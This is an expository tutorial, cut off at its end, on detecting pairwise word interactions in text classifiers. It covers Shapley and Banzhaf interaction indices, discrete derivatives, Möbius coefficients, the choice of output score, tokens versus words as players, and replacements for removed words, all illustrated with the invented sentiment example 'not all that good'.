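# Detecting pairwise word interactions in text classifiers with Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices, and checking the results

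## What an interaction between words is, and how a classifier becomes a cooperative game

A text classifier takes a piece of writing and returns a score for each of a few labels. A sentiment classifier, for example, scores a film review as positive or negative. Most classifiers are neural networks, and nobody can see from a network's parameters why one review scored high and another low. Explanation methods instead alter the text, run the classifier again and record how far the score moves. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one input, and SHAP, which borrows a formula from game theory, both use these records to give each word a number. A pairwise interaction index instead gives each pair of words a number, which measures how far the two words together move the score beyond what they do separately. The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices come from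 cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what players can achieve in groups and how to credit each of them for it.

The phrase "not good" shows why pairs of words matter, and it is the simplest case in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (Tsang, Enouen and Liu, 2021). Suppose a word-by-word method gives "not" a score of −2.5 and "good" a score of +0.5. These scores fit a classifier where "not" is negative in itself and outweighs the mildly positive "good", but they fit equally well a classifier where "not" reverses the meaning of "good". The first classifier should score "not bad" below "bad", and the second should score it above. Scoring each word in isolation doesn't solve the problem. As *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) points out, "not" has no sentiment of its own, so its isolated score should be near zero even in a sentence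 where it decides the label.

An interaction between two or more words is the difference between their joint effect on the classifier's output and the sum of their separate effects. In the survey's formal definition, a function has an interaction between two inputs if it cannot be written as the sum of two functions, one that doesn't depend on the first input and one that doesn't depend on the second. Game theory provides a way to measure how far a classifier departs from such a sum on a given sentence.

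### The sentence as a game

The players are the words of the sentence. A coalition is a set of words left in place while something neutral, such as a mask token, replaces the rest. The value function v(T) is the classifier's score when only the words in T are present. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) uses the same setup and notes that the players can also be training examples, with v as the accuracy of a model trained on the coalition. For text, *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) regards all-or-nothing treatment as natural because a word is either present or absent. A sentence of n words has 2ⁿ coalitions, which is 16 for four words and more than a million for twenty.

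The example sentence is "not all that good", and the score is the log-odds of the positive label, the logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability of "positive". Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, +2.0 means about 88 per cent and −2.0 about 12 per cent. The scores below are invented, but they behave roughly as one would hope a sentiment classifier's scores would. Each row holds two of the sixteen coalitions, one without "good" and one with it.

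| Other words present | Score without "good" | Score with "good" | What "good" adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.0 | 2.0 | +2.0 |
| all | 0.0 | 2.0 | +2.0 |
| that | 0.0 | 2.0 | +2.0 |
| all, that | 0.0 | 2.6 | +2.6 |
| not | −1.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| not, all | −1.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| not, that | −1.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| not, all, that | −1.0 | −0.2 | +0.8 |

"Good" alone scores 2.0, "not good" scores −2.0, and the whole sentence scores −0.2, a probability of about 45 per cent, which is much milder than "not good" alone. The empty coalition scores zero here because the standard definition of a cooperative game requires it. A real classifier will usually give a blank sentence some other score, but subtracting that score from every entry doesn't change any interaction.

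### The discrete derivative

The last column of the table already contains the interaction. With no other word present, "good" adds 2.0. Once "not" is there, "good" takes 1.0 away. The presence of "not" has changed the contribution of "good" by −3.0, and that change is the discrete derivative of the pair. For words i and j and a context T, meaning the other words left in place, the formula is

$$\Delta_{ij}v(T)=v(T\cup\{i,j\})-v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})+v(T).$$

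The interaction is the score with both words, minus the score with only the first, minus the score with only the second, plus the score with neither. The result is the same whichever word one starts from. "Not" lowers the score of a blank sentence by 1.0 and the score of "good" by 4.0, so the difference is again −3.0. A value of zero means that the effects of the two words add up in this context.

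"Not" and "good" have four possible contexts in the example.

| Context | Both | "not" only | "good" only | Neither | Discrete derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | −2.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | −3.0 |
| all | −2.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | −3.0 |
| that | −2.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | −3.0 |
| all, that | −0.2 | −1.0 | 2.6 | 0.0 | −1.8 |

The interaction between "not" and "good" is −3.0 in three contexts and −1.8 in the full sentence, so it has no single value until we decide how to treat the contexts. Using only the full sentence, "not all that good", which is the only context the reviewer actually wrote, would miss how strongly the classifier responds to a bare "not good". Using only the bare pair would miss how "all that" weakens the interaction. Grabisch and Roubens argue in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players* that comparing the pair's worth with the sum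 of the two individual worths is too crude, and that one must also look at what happens when the two players join others. An interaction index is a weighted average of the discrete derivative over contexts. The Shapley interaction index gives equal total weight to each context size, and the Banzhaf interaction index gives equal weight to each context.

The four-score difference is much older than its use on text. A factorial experiment in agriculture tries every combination of two treatments to see whether their effects add up, and Tsang and colleagues trace such designs back to the Rothamsted research station in 1843. In game theory, Guillermo Owen proposed an averaged version for pairs of players in 1972. Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered it twenty years later, according to Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal, in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction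 indices*. Grabisch extended the index to larger groups, and in 1999 he and Roubens published the first axioms for the Shapley and Banzhaf versions. They also wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody in cooperative game theory had considered interaction before, which overlooks Owen's work. Twenty years later, in 2019, Dhamdhere and colleagues tried their own variant on text, using a convolutional network for film reviews. Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, used the Shapley interaction index to split reviews into phrases for three kinds of network, including the transformer BERT.

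### Möbius coefficients

The sixteen scores look like a lot of numbers, but five suffice to generate them. The Möbius coefficient of a set of words is the effect that appears only when the whole set is present, after one has subtracted the effects of all its subsets:

$$m(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T).$$

For a single word this is its score alone, less the blank score. For a pair it is the discrete derivative in the empty context. For "all", "that" and "good" it is the score of the three (2.6), minus the scores of the three pairs (0, 2.0 and 2.0), plus the scores of the three single words (0, 0 and 2.0), minus the blank score (0), which leaves 0.6. The coefficients that are not zero in the example game are:

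| Words | Möbius coefficient |
|---|---|
| good | +2.0 |
| not | −1.0 |
| not, good | −3.0 |
| all, that, good | +0.6 |
| not, all, that, good | +1.2 |

A coalition's score is the sum of the coefficients of every set inside it. The whole sentence contains all five sets, so its score is 2.0 − 1.0 − 3.0 + 0.6 + 1.2 = −0.2. *shapiq* (2024), which presents a software library for these quantities, notes that the Möbius coefficients are the only measure with this property. It also lists their other names. The most common in papers on neural networks is "Harsanyi dividend".

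The coefficients explain the odd −1.8. Fujimoto and colleagues give the general rule that the discrete derivative of a pair in context T is the sum of the Möbius coefficients of every set made up of the pair and any number of words from T, including none. For "not" and "good" in the context "all that", the coefficients that contribute are those of the pair itself (−3.0) and of all four words (+1.2), which sum to −1.8. The coefficient of +0.6 is left out because its set does not contain "not". In this game, "all that" both slightly strengthens "good" and weakens the negation.

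A Möbius coefficient of zero for a pair of words doesn't mean that the classifier treats them independently, because they may still interact when other words are present. For example, "all" and "that" have a coefficient of zero as a pair, and adding both to a blank sentence doesn't change the score. But their discrete derivative is 2.6 − 2.0 − 2.0 + 2.0 = 0.6 when "good" is present, and 1.8 when "not good" is present.

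### Shapley and Banzhaf values of single words

The same table yields the single-word scores that most explanation tools report. The Shapley value of a word, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is the average amount that the word adds when one puts the words into a blank sentence one at a time, in random order. This amounts to averaging what the word adds within each context size first, and then averaging over the sizes. "Good" adds 2.0 to the empty context, 1.0 on average to contexts of one word, 0.2 on average to contexts of two words and 0.8 to the context of three. Its Shapley value is therefore 4.0/4 = 1.0. The Banzhaf value skips the grouping by size and takes the plain mean of the eight entries in the last column of the first table, which is 0.8. As formulas, both are

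$$\phi_i=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}p_T\,\bigl[v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T)\bigr],$$

where N is the set of all n words, and the weight of a context with t words is $p_T=1/\bigl(n\binom{n-1}{t}\bigr)$ for Shapley and $p_T=1/2^{n-1}$ for Banzhaf.

The Möbius coefficients give a shorter way to compute the Shapley value. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) shows that the Shapley value divides each coefficient equally among the words in its set. The value for "good" is therefore 2.0 − 3.0/2 + 0.6/3 + 1.2/4 = 1.0, as before. The next table compares these values with two cruder measures, the word's score alone and the change in score when the word is added last to complete the sentence.

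| Word | Alone | Added last | Shapley value | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | −1.0 | −2.8 | −2.2 | −2.35 |
| all | 0.0 | +1.8 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| that | 0.0 | +1.8 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| good | +2.0 | +0.8 | +1.0 | +0.8 |
| Sum | 1.0 | 1.6 | −0.2 | −0.95 |

Only the Shapley values sum to the score of the sentence. Game theorists call this property efficiency, and it is the main reason Shapley values are popular. The advantage of Banzhaf values, which Grabisch and Roubens use to characterise them, is that when two words are merged into a single unit, the unit's value equals the sum of the two separate values. Merging "not" and "good" gives a unit with a Banzhaf value of −1.55, which is −2.35 + 0.8. The unit's Shapley value is −1.4, while the separate Shapley values sum to −1.2.

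All four columns show "good" as a positive word and "not" as a negative one, so none of them reveals that "not" reverses "good". A second classifier that simply adds −2.2 for "not", 0.5 each for "all" and "that", and 1.0 for "good" would have the same Shapley values as the example game and give the sentence the same score, −0.2. Yet all its discrete derivatives are zero, and it scores "not good" at −1.2, above the example game's −1.0 + −1.0 = −2.0, because "good" raises its score in every context. The Shapley values alone therefore cannot distinguish the two classifiers. Grabisch and Roubens made the same complaint about values in general, that they average what a player contributes but do not explain why the player contributes it.

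### Reading the sign

The sign of an interaction is not enough to tell whether two words are complementary or redundant. In game theory, Fujimoto and colleagues call a positive interaction complementary, because the two players achieve more together than apart, and a negative one redundant. These terms suit firms or voters, who seldom contribute a negative amount, but words often do, and the terms then no longer fit. The following pairs are examples, again with invented log-odds and a blank score of zero.

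| Pair | First alone | Second alone | Both | Discrete derivative | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not, good | −1.0 | +2.0 | −2.0 | −3.0 | reversal |
| great, excellent | +2.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 | −2.0 | redundancy |
| warm, funny | +2.0 | +2.0 | +3.0 | −1.0 | saturation |
| bad, awful | −2.0 | −2.0 | −3.0 | +1.0 | saturation |
| not, bad | −1.0 | −2.0 | +1.0 | +4.0 | reversal |
| painfully, funny | −1.0 | +1.5 | +2.5 | +2.0 | intensification |

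A negative value can thus mean that one word reverses the other's effect, that the second word repeats the first and adds nothing, or that both words still contribute, but each contributes less. Telling these cases apart requires the four scores. The example game contains two of them, and the discrete derivative is negative in both. In the bare phrase "not good", the word "good" lowers the score by 1.0, which is a reversal. In the full sentence, "good" raises the score by 0.8, compared with 2.6 without "not", which is a weakening.

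*Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) found the patterns in the last rows of the table in DistilBERT, a small transformer, after training it on film reviews. Its method uses gradients instead of deleting words, but the signs have the same meaning. "Painfully" counted against a review but had a large positive interaction with "funny". Several negative adjectives for the same film interacted positively with one another because each one lowers the score less when others are already present.

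Researchers have disagreed about that last pattern. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, object that an explanation which marks "bad" and "awful" as a positive pair is not interpretable. They propose reporting the score with both words minus the score with neither, which would be −3.0 in the table above. Both numbers are correct, but −3.0 is the pair's total effect on the score, while +1.0 is the interaction, the difference between that effect and the sum of the two words' separate effects. Printing +1.0 in green next to "bad, awful" will mislead people, but that is a problem with the display rather than the number.

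Two conventions cause further confusion. Dhamdhere and colleagues use "complementarity" for an interaction whose sign is opposite to that of the words' own effects, which is nearly the reverse of how game theorists use the term. The sign of an interaction also depends on which label is scored. The log-odds of "negative" are the log-odds of "positive" with the sign flipped, so every interaction changes sign too. Chen and colleagues score whichever label the classifier predicted, so a positive interaction in their method means that the words jointly support that label, even if it is "negative".

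### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful when it agrees with what the model computes, and plausible when it agrees with what people expect. The difference is clearest when the model is wrong. Janizek and colleagues gave the sentence "this movie was not bad" to DistilBERT, which classified it as positive with 98.2 per cent confidence, and to a simpler convolutional network, which classified it as negative with 97.6 per cent confidence. They found a positive interaction between "not" and "bad" in DistilBERT, but mostly negative interactions, such as between "movie" and "bad", in the convolutional network. English speakers would expect both explanations to show "not" reversing "bad", so such an explanation of the convolutional network would be plausible, but it would almost certainly be unfaithful.

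People's approval of an explanation is therefore weak evidence about the model. Chen and colleagues claim that their explanations are both faithful to the model and plausible to people. They test faithfulness by deleting the highest-scoring words and checking how the prediction changes, and plausibility by asking human judges. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu compare their explanations with sentiment labels that human annotators gave to phrases, which measures plausibility. A method that described English well would score well on this comparison even if the classifier had learned something else.

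Implausible results are harder to judge. In a review that opens "A crisp psychological drama", Dhamdhere and colleagues measured an interaction between "A" and "crisp" equal to 0.48 of the total change in score, although "A" has almost no effect by itself. They suggest that "crisp" counts for more at the start of a review. If so, the method has found an effect that grammar would not predict. But the network may instead have been reacting to the zero vector that they put in place of each missing word, and we can't tell which explanation is right from plausibility alone. Plausibility also can't tell us what a missing interaction means. Dhamdhere and colleagues write that a network without a detectable interaction between "not" and "good" needs fixing, but the same result would appear if the network were fine and the measurement poor.

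Anyone who audits a classifier is better served by an exact account of why it decided as it did than by an explanation that matches intuition, because an auditor is looking for the cases where the classifier departs from intuition. Tsang and colleagues allow in their 2021 survey that the intuitive explanation may sometimes be preferable, and this may be true for a customer who wants a rough idea of why a filter rejected a comment.

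## Choosing the output score, the word units and the replacement for removed words

Computing the sixteen scores of the example game with a real classifier requires choosing which number is the score, which pieces of text are the players, and what replaces a missing word. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) sorts 26 explanation methods by how each one removes features, which output it examines and how it summarises the results. An interaction index only summarises the scores, so any distortion in them carries over to the index.

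### The output score

Suppose a classifier gives a blank text log-odds of 0, and two words each add 2, whether or not the other is there.

| Words present | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0.500 |
| first only | 2 | 0.881 |
| second only | 2 | 0.881 |
| both | 4 | 0.982 |
| Discrete derivative | 0 | −0.28 |

In log-odds the interaction is 4 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 0. In probabilities it is 0.982 − 0.881 − 0.881 + 0.5 = −0.28, which looks like strong redundancy. The −0.28 comes entirely from the sigmoid, which converts log-odds into probabilities. One word alone raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.881, so the other can add at most 0.119.

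Even the sign of the interaction depends on the rest of the text. If the other words put the log-odds at −4, each of the two words alone raises the probability from 0.018 to 0.119, both together raise it to 0.5, and the interaction is +0.28. If the other words put the log-odds at −2, the interaction is 0. An index averages over contexts, so on the probability scale it mixes these effects of the logistic curve with any interaction between the words in log-odds. Shapley values of single features have the same problem. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) shows that when a model is additive in log-odds, a feature's Shapley value on that scale depends only on the feature's own value, but on the probability scale it also depends on all the other features and their variance.

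Statisticians who study yes-or-no outcomes therefore state the scale on which they measure interactions. *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) defines "no interaction" separately for differences in probability, log-probability and log-odds. The two words above have an interaction of −0.46 when the score is the log-probability, so their interaction is different on each of these three reasonable scales.

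If one word reverses the direction of another's effect, it does so on every scale that keeps the scores in the same order. "Good" raises the score of a blank text but lowers the score of "not", so the discrete derivative of "not" and "good" in the empty context is negative on every such scale (−3.0 in log-odds and −0.53 in probabilities). In the full sentence, "not" only weakens the effect of "good". "Good" raises the score both with and without "not", so a different scale could make the two increases equal. A change of scale can also make intensification nearly disappear: "all" and "that" interact by 0.6 in log-odds when "good" is present but by only 0.05 in probabilities, because "good" alone already scores 0.88.

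Log-odds are the better default for finding out how a classifier combines words, but probability is the right scale for questions about consequences. Log-odds would mislead a moderator who wants to know how far two words together changed the chance that a filter flags a comment, because they rise by 2.3 when the probability rises only from 0.999 to 0.9999. If the filter deletes every comment above a fixed threshold, the score can be the decision itself, 0 or 1. The two additive words then have an interaction of +1 if the threshold lies at log-odds of 3, since only both together cross it, and −1 if it lies at 1, since either one is enough. Both values describe the filter's decisions correctly, but neither is evidence that the classifier does more than add the two words' contributions to the log-odds.

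Covert and colleagues also list methods that score the classifier's loss, a measure of how wrong its prediction is. These methods need the true label and measure whether words make the prediction more or less correct. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the negative loss on one text is the logarithm of the probability of the true label, so using it as the score would also give the interaction of −0.46 above.

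### Which class, and against what

With two classes, the log-odds of one are the difference between the two logits, the raw scores that the network computes before converting them into probabilities. With three or more classes, there are several possible output scores. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of single-feature methods, use the logit of one target class. This is convenient, but a logit is meaningful only relative to the other logits. If a pair of words raises every class's logit by 1, no probability changes, but the target logit has an interaction of +1.

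The log-odds of one class against all the rest avoid that problem, but they can show an interaction between two words that don't interact in any logit. For example, a news classifier has the labels sport, politics and business, and all three logits are 0 for a text without either word. One word adds 2 to the politics logit and the other adds 2 to the business logit. The log-odds of "sport" are −0.69 with neither word, −2.13 with either and −2.69 with both, which gives an interaction of +0.87 because the two words strengthen different rivals. A contrast between two named classes, such as the sport logit minus the politics logit, has an interaction of 0 here. The contrast is better when there is an obvious rival label, and one class against the rest is better when the question is simply "why sport?".

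The chosen score must stay the same for every coalition. The usual practice is to take the class that the classifier predicts for the full text and score that class in every coalition. Recording the highest probability for each masked text instead may mean comparing the score for "sport" in one coalition with the score for "business" in another.

A prompted language model has no classification layer, but it assigns a probability to every possible next token (the unit of text it processes). The prompt gives the review, asks whether it is positive or negative, and ends where the answer should begin. The score is the log-probability of "positive" minus the log-probability of "negative". For example, log-probabilities of −1.2 and −0.7 give a score of −0.5. The score equals the log-odds of "positive" if the only allowed answers are the two labels. Any constant bias towards one label cancels in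 the discrete derivative.

In this example, the two labels together hold about 80 per cent of the probability. This share is worth recording for every coalition, because a fragment such as "not … good" may shift most of the probability to answers like "mixed" or "unclear", and the score then compares two unlikely answers. Single-token labels are the easiest to use. For longer labels, one adds the log-probabilities of the tokens, so labels with more tokens tend to have lower totals. If a provider returns only text, one can estimate the probabilities by sampling answers and counting them, but these estimates are much noisier. With 100 answers, an estimated probability near 0.5 has a standard error of 0.05, and a discrete derivative computed from four such estimates has a standard error of 0.1.

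### Tokens, words or phrases as players

Language models and transformer classifiers such as BERT receive text as subword tokens. The tokeniser leaves common words whole and breaks rarer ones into pieces, so "unwatchable" might become "un" and "watchable". Suppose "un" alone scores 0, "watchable" alone +1.0 and the whole word −3.0. The interaction between the two pieces is −4.0, which is larger in size than the one between "not" and "good", but it shows only that the classifier recognises the word. Any subword vocabulary produces such interactions, because a piece often means little without its neighbour. They are real but predictable without running the classifier, and they push the interactions between words lower in a ranking by size.

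The remedy is to treat each word as one player, so that all its tokens are kept or removed together. This also reduces computation. For a sentence of 12 words and 18 tokens, the number of coalitions falls from 262,144 to 4,096 and the number of pairs from 153 to 66. Tokens remain the right unit for studying the tokeniser itself, for instance to find out whether a misspelling that splits "terrible" into unusual pieces gets past a filter.

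Words can also be grouped into phrases. If "all that" becomes a single player in the example game, eight coalitions remain instead of sixteen. "Not" and "good" then have only two contexts, with discrete derivatives of −3.0 without "all that" and −1.8 with it. The plain average is −2.4, compared with −2.7 over the four contexts of the original game. The choice of units therefore changes the result even for a pair of words that are not grouped. The interaction between "all" and "that" can no longer be measured, but the +0.6 effect that required all three words "all", "that" and "good" becomes a pairwise interaction between "all that" and "good". Grouping is therefore useful when the effect of a fixed expression would otherwise be spread over larger sets of words. For a long document, whole sentences may be the only computationally feasible players.

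Words have to be grouped using punctuation, a grammatical parser or a list of expressions, independently of the measured interactions. If someone merges the words that interact most and measures again, the second results can't be used as a test.

Some text should not be a player. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) used several datasets that pair a question with a document, and it never removed the question, because the question tells the classifier what to do with the document. The instructions in a prompt should also stay in place. Punctuation can stay in place or be removed together with the word before it.

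### What to put in place of a removed word

If the coalition is "not" and "good", then "all" and "that" are removed, but the classifier still needs an input. There are at least seven ways to construct one. The sampled words in the last two rows are invented examples.

| Replacement | What the classifier receives | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | not (zeros) (zeros) good | the response when two positions carry no word |
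| Padding token | not (padding) (padding) good | the response when filler stands inside the sentence |
| Mask token | not (mask) (mask) good | the response when two unknown words stand between |
| Attention mask | not (hidden) (hidden) good | the response when the other words have no access to these two |
| Deletion | not good | the response to a shorter sentence |
| Independent words | not river seven good | the average response to "not" and "good" amid unrelated words |
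| Fitted words | not even remotely good | the average response to plausible sentences with these two words in place |

A network turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. A removed word can be replaced with the zero vector, which sets every number in its embedding to zero, or with padding, a special token that fills short texts up to a common length. The names for these methods overlap. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) uses "zero erasure" for inserting the token numbered zero in BERT's vocabulary, which is the padding token and not a list of zeros. Padding normally stands at the end of a text, and the software usually tells the network to ignore it. Without that instruction, the network processes padding in the middle of a sentence as an unfamiliar token.

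The mask token comes from BERT's first stage of training, when the network learned to predict hidden words. It is the most natural way to mark a removed word, but a classifier's training on its own task may not have included it, so Kim and colleagues left it out of their comparison. Hase and colleagues tested it. They trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa classifiers (RoBERTa is a close relative of BERT) on each of two datasets, removed 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens at random, and measured how much accuracy fell with each replacement. It fell least with the mask token and the attention mask, which stops the other tokens from using the removed ones. On film reviews, BERT was up to 10.45 points less accurate with zero vectors than with mask tokens. These are small models from before 2021, and accuracy is only a proxy for how unusual the input is for the network, but the result is evidence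 against ruling out the mask token on principle.

Deletion produces ordinary-looking text, and in the example it produces a sentence that people write. However, it also moves every later word forward. "Not" and "good" are three places apart in the original and adjacent after deletion, so the score combines the loss of two words with a change of position. Deletion can also create a meaning that the writer never expressed. Deleting "only" from "not only funny but smart" gives "not funny but smart", and the classifier's response to that negation affects the measured interaction between "not" and "funny". A mask token would at least keep those two words apart.

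The other replacements keep the sentence the same length and give three definitions of the value function. Let f be the classifier's score, x_T the words in coalition T, r a fixed filler, X a text drawn at random, and X_T̄ the words of X at the removed positions.

$$\text{fixed: } v(T)=f(x_T,\,r)$$
$$\text{independent: } v(T)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_T,\,X_{\bar T})\bigr]$$
$$\text{fitted: } v(T)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_T=x_T\bigr]$$

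The independent version averages over replacement words chosen without regard to the words left in place. These can be taken together from one real text, which keeps them coherent with each other, or drawn one at a time from the whole vocabulary. The fitted version averages over words that tend to occur alongside the kept ones, usually supplied by a language model. Lu, Ma and Zhang (2023), in *Asymmetric feature interaction for interpreting model predictions*, show the difference on a review that begins "the issue of faith". Independent sampling may continue it with "time changer may not", and fitted sampling with "is not very important". As Sarpong and Commey note, the two definitions agree only if the features are independent, which the words of a sentence never are.

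The choice of replacement also changes the reference point, v of the empty coalition. This is the score of four masks in a row if removed words become mask tokens, and the average score of typical texts if they are replaced with fitted words. In the second case, the reference point is positive if the training reviews are mostly positive.

### Language models without a mask token

A model trained only to predict the next token, as most chat models are, usually has no mask token. Deleting the removed words always works, but it causes the position shifts described above. Someone who runs the model on their own machine can instead hide the words with an attention mask and keep the original position numbers. With a commercial interface that accepts only text, the only other fixed replacement is a visible filler such as an underscore, an ellipsis or the word "something".

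A language model treats a filler such as "___" as part of the text. It may interpret "not ___ ___ good" as a fill-in-the-gap exercise or a censored insult, and score it accordingly. Explaining in the prompt that underscores stand for missing words may help, as long as the explanation is the same for every coalition, including the full sentence. Using sampled words as replacements avoids the problem because every input then consists of ordinary words. If the replacements should fit the surrounding text, a second language model can generate them. Scoring one short example with two different fillers is a quick way to check how much the scores depend on the filler.

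### Input marginalization and the order of averaging

Kim and colleagues developed the best-known version of fitted sampling for text. In their example, a sentiment classifier gives "It's also, clearly, great fun." a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the comma after "clearly" with a padding token lowers the probability to 0.890, a drop of about 1.75 in log-odds. They attribute the drop to the strangeness of the input.

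Their method, input marginalization, puts a mask token at the position and uses BERT to estimate the likelihood of each word in its vocabulary there. The method then runs the classifier on the sentence with each candidate in turn and averages the classifier's probabilities, weighted by BERT's likelihoods. The classifier gives 0.977 when "a" replaces the comma and 0.457 when "not" does, but "not" has a likelihood of only 0.002 there, so it barely affects the average. BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 entries, and the method skips those with a likelihood below 0.00001. When two words are removed, it averages over pairs of candidates, estimating the likelihood of one word with the other already in place.

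Over 500 explanations, words that human annotators had marked as neutral received an average score of 0.053 with input marginalization, against 0.175 with padding. A lower score is better for neutral words, but this comparison measures plausibility, not faithfulness. The paper's faithfulness test replaced the highest-scoring words and tracked how fast the prediction fell, and input marginalization did slightly better there too. But the test also drew its replacement words from BERT, which favours input marginalization because it does the same.

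The order of averaging and converting to log-odds matters more for interactions than for single words. Kim and colleagues average the probabilities first, then convert the result to log-odds. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that this need not equal the average of the log-odds, and gives the example of a log-odds score that is 0 or 4 with equal chance. The average of the log-odds is 2, but the average of the two probabilities is 0.741, which converts to log-odds of 1.05.

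That gap can create an interaction in a classifier that only adds up word contributions. Suppose two words each contribute +2, and the word that replaces either of them contributes +2 or −2 with equal chance.

| Words kept | Possible log-odds | Average of the log-odds | Log-odds of the average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 4, 0, 0, −4 | 0 | 0 |
| first only | 4, 0 | 2 | 1.05 |
| second only | 4, 0 | 2 | 1.05 |
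| both | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Discrete derivative | | 0 | +1.90 |

Averaging probabilities over the replacements is correct for estimating the probability of the label given only the remaining words, because probability theory handles missing information by averaging over its possible values. Averaging log-odds is safer for testing whether the classifier combines two words, because a classifier that is additive in log-odds will then have no interactions, as long as the replacements are chosen independently of the remaining words.

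### Should the replacements fit the words that remain?

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that replacements should fit the features that are kept. The data manifold is the region of possible inputs where real data lie, and splicing unrelated pieces together produces inputs outside it. A network isn't trained on such inputs, so its outputs for them may be arbitrary, and they call explanations built on those outputs "garbage-in-garbage-out". In one of their tests, an outlier detector had to flag records whose first five features broke the usual pattern. Explanations that sampled replacements independently of the kept features failed to rank those five highest in a quarter of cases when the data had little noise and in two-thirds when they had more. Explanations that sampled replacements to fit the kept features made far fewer errors.

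In another experiment, on concealment, they trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned a copy with a penalty for depending on sex. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5 per cent of the people. Under independent sampling, sex had an average Shapley value of zero in the copy. The two networks' explanations were similar under fitted sampling. The copy presumably drew the same information from other columns, which an auditor looking for discrimination would want to know.

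Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue the opposite with a small example that is hard to refute. A function takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns the first and ignores the second. In the data, the two inputs are always equal. When both are 1, the scores are as follows.

| Inputs kept | Fitted sampling | Independent sampling |
|---|---|---|
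| neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| first only | 1 | 1 |
| second only | 1 | 0.5 |
| both | 1 | 1 |
| Discrete derivative | −0.5 | 0 |

With fitted sampling, knowing the second input reveals the first, so the second receives a Shapley value of 0.25 although the function never uses it. The same four scores also give an interaction of −0.5 between the two inputs. Such pairs are common in language. Suppose a classifier responds to "Angeles" but ignores "Los". A language model that fills the gap after "Los" will nearly always write "Angeles", so "Los" alone produces nearly the full effect. The index then shows a redundancy between the two words that comes from English rather than from the classifier.

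Janzing and colleagues give a causal reason for preferring independent sampling. An algorithm's inputs cause its output, however the corresponding things in the world are related. To learn the effect of one input, we set it to a value and leave the others as they would have been, because setting an input by hand gives us no new information about the others. Covert and colleagues prefer fitted sampling. They argue from probability theory that, once we assume a distribution of the data, it is the only form of removal that obeys the standard axioms. Both arguments are sound, but the first concerns the effect of changing an input, while the second concerns what can be predicted from part of an input.

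In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) make the choice between independent and fitted sampling depend on the purpose, and they give an example for each. In the first, loan applicants want to know what to change. Chen and colleagues ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and reset up to ten of them, one by one, to the average. The model's estimate of the risk of default fell much further when the ranking came from independent sampling, because fitted sampling had spread credit to features that the model didn't use. In the second, researchers look for genes that affect the response to a cancer drug. In a simulation where the response depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, fitted sampling recovered more of the 40, because the correlated genes deserved some credit in this case. Chen and colleagues add that being true to the model is the better aim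 in most uses of explainable AI. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice a source of controversy.

Whether a classifier combines "not" and "good" is a question about the model, so the causal argument applies, and words chosen to fit the context should not be the only replacement. But replacements that ignore the context can produce unreasonable inputs such as "not river seven good", and a network can react to these in ways unrelated to how it handles real sentences. Mask tokens also ignore the context, but a network trained with them may handle them better. They can still shift its predictions systematically, a problem known as missingness bias.

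Experiments on text have not shown that one replacement is best. Lu and colleagues compared random words, padding, words from a general language model, and words from a language model trained on the classifier's own data. The last is meant to avoid fluent text that is unlike the classifier's data, such as a line of news in a film review. They ranked words by a directed variant of the Shapley interaction and deleted the top fifth. On short film reviews, random words gave the largest drop in the prediction for both BERT and RoBERTa. On longer Yelp reviews, the language model trained on the classifier's data did best with BERT, and the general one did best with RoBERTa. The test evaluates rankings of single words, so it provides little evidence about whether any particular interaction is right.

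The sensible approach is to measure every pair with one fixed replacement that the classifier handles well, then remeasure the strongest pairs with fitted words. An interaction that appears only with fitted words probably comes from how the words occur together in the language, while one that appears only with the fixed replacement may come from the classifier's response to the replacement itself.

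## Choosing an interaction index

In the example game, the discrete derivative of "not" and "good" is −3.0 in three contexts and −1.8 in the fourth. An interaction index averages these four numbers, and the indices in use differ in how much each context counts. For words i and j in a text of n words, they all have the form

$$I_{ij}=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}w_t\,\Delta_{ij}v(T),$$

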